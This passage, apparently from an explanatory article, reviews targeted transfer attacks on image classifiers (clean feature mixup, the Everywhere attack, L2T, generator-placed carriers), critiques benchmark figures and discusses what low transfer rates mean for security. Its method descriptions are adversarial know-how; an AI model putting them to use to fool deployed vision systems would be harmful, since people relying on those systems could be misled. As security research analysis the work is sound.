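| Po+Trip | 100.0% | 5.0% | 7.7% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% |
| Clean feature mixup (CFM) | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 47.6% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.0% |
| M3D | 88.5% | 89.2% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 61.9% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 77.6% |

In Wang and colleagues' table, L2T does at least as well as Everywhere on every network and nearly twice as well on ViT, yet they call Everywhere the state of the art among attacks that transform the input. They may have meant only attacks designed for targeted use, since L2T began as an untargeted attack.

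They also conclude that attacks on a network's inner layers consistently beat attacks on its logits, but their own results contradict this. FFT, which fine-tunes the image using a middle layer, reached 11.5 percent on VGG-16, about half the rate of the logit attack. Po+Trip did worse still. They list it with the inner-layer attacks, but its loss uses the logits.

M3D's figures may not be strictly comparable with the others, because Wang and colleagues don't say how many target classes they used. M3D trains a generator, as TTP does, and Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested TTP on only ten target classes in *Everywhere Attack* because TTP needs a separate generator for each class.

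A high untargeted success rate is a poor predictor of the targeted rate. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, makes VGG-16 misclassify 96.8 percent of the images in the untargeted test, slightly more than L2T's 95.1 percent. In the targeted test, BSR makes VGG-16 predict the chosen class for 27.2 percent of the images, compared with 80.5 percent for L2T.

Extra surrogates don't guarantee targeted transfer either. The benchmark's basic ensemble attack produced the target class at least 98.9 percent of the time on ResNet-50, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3, but at most 0.9 percent of the time on the four transformers. Wang and colleagues don't list the surrogates for this test, but given the high rates on those first three networks, they were probably among them. The benchmark's ensemble attacks use MI-FGSM by default, so this one probably lacked the random resizing that helps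 targeted attacks so much.

### Mixing in features from other images

Clean feature mixup, or CFM, makes the target class compete with evidence for other classes. During the attack, it randomly mixes the surrogate's features for the attacked image with its features for unaltered images. If h is the output of one layer, x′ the attacked image and c a clean one, the next layer receives roughly

(1 − a) · h(x′) + a · h(c)

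where a is a random weight. Suppose the target is a monkey and c shows a bus. One feature responds to fur, with a value of 4 for the attacked image and 0 for the bus. Another responds to wheels, with values of 0 and 6. With a = 0.25, the next layer receives 3 for fur and 1.5 for wheels. The attack has to make the surrogate answer "monkey" even though the fur signal is weaker and there is now some evidence for a bus.

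This helps because the victim may respond more weakly than the surrogate to the target's features, and the victim may have a different strongest competing class. Since c changes at random, the perturbation has to overcome many competing classes, including some that the surrogate alone would never have ranked highly.

In tests by Zeng and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CFM raised the targeted transfer rate from the logit attack's 61.9 percent to 77.2 percent on VGG-16, from 9.1 to 41.4 percent on Inception v3, and from 13.4 to 41.5 percent on the transformer Swin. Both attacks also used momentum, resizing and blurring, so these methods don't account for the gain.

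### Many small targets instead of one

The Everywhere attack is based on the observation that networks may rely on different parts of an image to recognize the target class. Zeng and colleagues examined this with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that contribute most to a class score. In one example, they used VGG-16 to alter an image so that classifiers would label it a marmoset. For the marmoset class, VGG-16 relied on the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50 relied on the lower right of the picture, and the attack failed on ResNet-50.

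The Everywhere attack aims to spread evidence for the target class across the image. At each step it divides the image into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks and picks nine of the 16 at random. For each one, it makes a copy of the image with everything outside that block set to the dataset's average colour. It then attacks the nine copies and the whole image together, all towards the same target class, so that a single block must be able to produce the target on its own.

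As expected, the logit attack produced a perturbation showing one large chickadee when it started from a plain grey image using a slightly robust ResNet-50, while the version with Everywhere produced at least four small ones.

To test the explanation, Zeng and colleagues measured how much of the victim's highlighted region the surrogate's region covers:

C = |Aᵥ ∩ Aₛ| / |Aᵥ|

Here Aᵥ and Aₛ are the regions that Grad-CAM highlights for the victim and the surrogate. With a VGG-16 surrogate and cross-entropy loss, Everywhere raised the average coverage from 0.378 to 0.645 for ResNet-50's region and from 0.251 to 0.504 for Inception v3's.

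Coverage rises whenever the surrogate's region grows, and would be 1 if that region filled the image, so the increase mostly confirms that the attack spreads its evidence. Spreading is also far from sufficient for targeted transfer. Coverage of Inception v3's region doubled, but targeted success on that network rose only from 0.0 to 1.8 percent, compared with a rise from 0.3 to 16.4 percent on ResNet-50.

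Everywhere is an add-on to other attacks, and it improved every one that Zeng and colleagues tried. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised the logit attack's average transfer rate over four victims from 38.6 to 49.7 percent, and CFM's from 60.9 to 69.8 percent. However, the versions with Everywhere process ten images per step instead of one, and Zeng and colleagues did not compare the attacks at equal computation, so part of the gain may come from averaging gradients over more views of an image.

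### Learning which transformations to use

L2T (Learn to Transform) extends the idea behind input diversity, which applies the same kind of transformation, random resizing, throughout the attack. As the attack proceeds, L2T learns which combination of transformations from a pool to apply at each iteration, since the most useful combination may change as the image changes.

Variety alone probably doesn't explain L2T's lead, because other attacks in the benchmark also transform the image heavily. DeCoWA stretches and bends it, but makes VGG-16 predict the target class for only 20.7 percent of the images. Choosing the transformations during the attack may explain the lead, but the benchmark has no version of L2T that picks them at random, so it can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of variety. It also doesn't include how much computation each attack needed.

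### Why the logit attack fell from 63 to 23 percent

The benchmark's rate for the logit attack on VGG-16 is far below the rate Zhao and colleagues originally reported. Two other groups came close to the original rate with similar settings, so it was not a fluke.

| Test of the logit attack from ResNet-50 | Iterations | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 300 | 62.7% | 9.4% |
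| Weng and colleagues | 300 | 62.4% | 10.9% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 200 | 61.9% | 9.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 300 | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The rate on Inception v3 doubled while the rate on VGG-16 fell by almost two thirds, so the benchmark's attack isn't simply weaker. CFM shows a milder version of the same pattern. Its rate on VGG-16 is 23 points lower in the benchmark than in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, but its rates on Inception v3 and Swin are about 5 points higher.

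A different surrogate could produce this pattern. Wang and colleagues recommend the updated ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used library of trained networks. They say these weights come from training with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. They probably followed their own advice, though they don't say so. If they did, their ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the earlier ones but different weights, and therefore different gradients.

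Such a change could easily affect targeted transfer. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, augmenting the surrogate's training data with CutMix sharply reduced it. The benchmark doesn't compare the old ResNet-50 weights with the new ones, so we can only guess whether the new ones have this problem.

The logit attack also reached the target for only 57.2 percent of the images on the surrogate, and images that fail there are unlikely to succeed on other models. These failures explain only part of the drop. Even if every image that succeeded on VGG-16 had also succeeded on the surrogate, only 40 percent (22.8 / 57.2) of the surrogate's successes would have transferred.

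New weights can't be the whole reason the logit attack reached only 57.2 percent on the surrogate, because Po+Trip, CFM and Everywhere all reached at least 99.1 percent on it. The attack by Weng and colleagues did about as poorly as the logit attack, with 56.5 percent on the surrogate and 21.9 percent on VGG-16. Its loss lowers the scores of competing classes, which the logit loss doesn't, so the choice of loss probably isn't the cause. Weng and colleagues built their attack on the code of Zhao and colleagues, and the two attacks may share some other setting that works poorly on the new surrogate.

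One possible reason that tests of the logit attack report different targeted rates is that they combine it with different transformations. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), which introduced RAP, tested the logit loss from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 for 400 iterations. The targeted rate was 0.1 percent with momentum alone, 1.5 percent with random resizing, and 5.8 percent with Admix, which blends a little of another picture into the input. Adding a variant of RAP to Admix raised the rate to 19.6 percent.

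Wang and colleagues also shrank the images from 299 to 224 pixels a side and used steps of 1.6, whereas Zhao and colleagues used steps of 2. The step size probably made little difference, since ten steps of 1.6 reach the limit of 16 and the attack ran for 300 steps. The effect of the image size is harder to guess.

It is safest not to compare targeted rates from different test set-ups, even when the surrogate has the same name, until someone runs the attack with both sets of weights and everything else fixed. The drop is not evidence that VGG-16 has become harder to attack.

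### Defended victims, and a suspicious 45 percent

L2T's targeted success rate varied widely across the benchmark's five defences. L2T produced the target class for 86.8 percent of the images on HGD, the denoising defence, which therefore gave almost no protection. The rate was only 2.7 percent on NRP and 2.9 percent on DiffPure, which also clean the image. It was 0.2 percent on the adversarially trained network and 0.0 percent on randomised smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of an image.

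In all the targeted tables, only OPS exceeded a transfer rate of 0.3 percent on the adversarially trained victim, with a listed rate of 45.2 percent. OPS transforms the image and adds random perturbations before computing gradients.

This figure probably counts errors of any kind. The benchmark's only formula for success counts every wrong answer, and by that measure even I-FGSM scored 39.7 percent on this victim in the untargeted test. The rest of the OPS row is just as odd, because OPS averages 47.9 percent on the five defended victims but only 23.7 percent on the seven ordinary ones, whereas every other strong attack does much worse on the defended group.

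The results for the untargeted version of OPS also make the 45.2 percent figure hard to believe. That version raised this victim's error rate to 60.9 percent, only 21 points above I-FGSM. An attack that adds so few errors when any wrong class counts is unlikely to push almost half of all images into one chosen class. Judging by the published numbers, the table probably contains a mistake, but confirming it would require checking the benchmark's code.

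The other attacks, which used ordinary surrogates, had near-zero transfer rates. In tests by Springer and colleagues, more robust surrogates worked better against robust victims, so an attacker with a more robust surrogate might do better than the benchmark suggests.

### Putting the target in the background

In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (September 2026), Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues dropped the pixel budget and changed the content of the picture. They used FLUX, an image generator, to place a second object, which they call the carrier, behind the main subject. Gradients from ResNet-50 steered the generator towards the target class. The test paired 20 subjects, such as a particular dog or teapot, with 30 ImageNet target classes, and used five other networks as victims.

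Without a carrier, the attack made ResNet-50 predict the target class for 93.3 percent of the images, but it did the same to the victim models for only 0.2 percent. The generator had no strict limit on pixel changes, so such a limit is not the only thing that stops targeted attacks from transferring. At this setting, however, the generator changed the subject very little.

The carrier could be an object that somewhat resembles the target, such as a minivan when the target was an ambulance. It could be a hybrid, such as a yellow vehicle with some features of a school bus, or an actual example of the target class. To build the image, Jiang and colleagues pasted the subject onto a new background, repainted the background before the attack, or repainted it during the attack. The table shows how often the target was among a victim's five most probable classes, averaged over the victims.

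| Carrier | Pasted subject | Background repainted before the attack | Background repainted during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar object | 7.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Hybrid | 15.2% | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| Target class itself | 34.2% | 52.1% | 55.1% |

The corresponding rate without a carrier was 2.2 percent. The hybrid helped only with the pasted subject. Jiang and colleagues explain that the generator often failed to draw the target's features when it repainted an existing background.

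The large rates in the last row overstate the attack's effect, because even without an attack, a network may list "castle" for a picture that contains one. Among images with a target carrier, the target was in the victims' top five for about 36 percent before the attack and an average of 47 percent afterwards, so the attack added about 11 points.

To test the carrier's role on ResNet-50 more directly, Jiang and colleagues took 1,130 successful images with pasted subjects and painted the visible part of the carrier white. ResNet-50 no longer gave the target class in 52.8 percent of them. In the others, the rest of the picture was enough to keep the target class, so the carrier was often not essential even on the surrogate.

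### A guarantee that needs a positive margin

Jiang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on targeted transfer. They imagine an ideal classifier whose probabilities reflect what the picture really shows. Its target margin γ is the probability of the target class minus that of the most probable other class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D between this classifier and a real victim is at most κ on average over victims.

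By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, a victim's probability for any class differs from the ideal one by at most √(D/2). In the worst case the target loses that much and its competitor gains as much, so the victim's margin is at least γ − √(2D). The victim gives the target class whenever D is below γ²/2. Markov's inequality limits how often D can exceed that value, which gives

P(victim gives the target class) ≥ 1 − 2κ/γ²

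With κ = 0.02, a margin of 0.5 guarantees transfer to at least 84 percent of victims. The lower bound falls to zero at a margin of 0.2, so transfer is no longer guaranteed for any share of victims.

The limit holds only when γ is positive, which means the ideal classifier must label the image as the target, and that is doubtful for these images. Jiang and colleagues asked three people to name the main subject of each of 5,400 attacked pictures, and in all but two the majority chose the original subject over the attack's target. A classifier that reflects what a picture shows would presumably give the same label, making the margin negative. The theorem also concerns the victim model's top prediction, whereas the table counts its top five. The experiment suggests that visible features of the target transfer better than perturbations fitted to one network, but the theorem adds little support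 for this.

### What a low rate means for a victim's security

A low targeted rate means that a given attack, made on a given surrogate, rarely produces the chosen class on the first attempt. Someone who needs a specific photograph to receive a specific label, and can't test it beforehand, will usually fail with such an attack. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses that transfer attacks don't guarantee success, even when their average success rate is high.

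The targeted transfer rate is a poor measure of how secure the victim model is. The same VGG-16 assigned the target class to 5.0 percent of the images under Po+Trip and 80.5 percent under L2T. A test can show that a model is vulnerable, but a low rate may only mean that the attack or the surrogate was a bad choice.

The success rate also depends on the attack when the target is a commercial system. Zeng and colleagues made targeted images on a single slightly robust ResNet-50 and sent 100 of them per attack to Google Cloud Vision. They counted successes the same way as Zhao and colleagues. The logit attack succeeded for 6 percent of the images, or 11 percent with Everywhere. CFM succeeded for 26 percent, or 47 percent with Everywhere.

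Low rates matter less when the attacker can try many images. If each image had an independent 5 percent chance of success, 20 images would give a 64 percent chance of at least one success. The true chance is probably lower, because an attack that fails on one image often fails on others for the same reason. Still, getting any one of a thousand images to pass as the target is much easier than getting a particular image to pass.

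A failed targeted attack can still do harm by causing some other error, as the FatFingers team's attacks did in the 2017 competition. If a safety system must recognise a stop sign, it may not matter much which wrong label the sign receives.

A low transfer rate does not protect a model whose weights leak. In the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues, the FatFingers team noted that targeted attacks with full access to a model generally succeeded, even against the adversarially trained models of the time. An attacker who can query the victim model can also use its outputs to find which changes bring an image closer to the target class.
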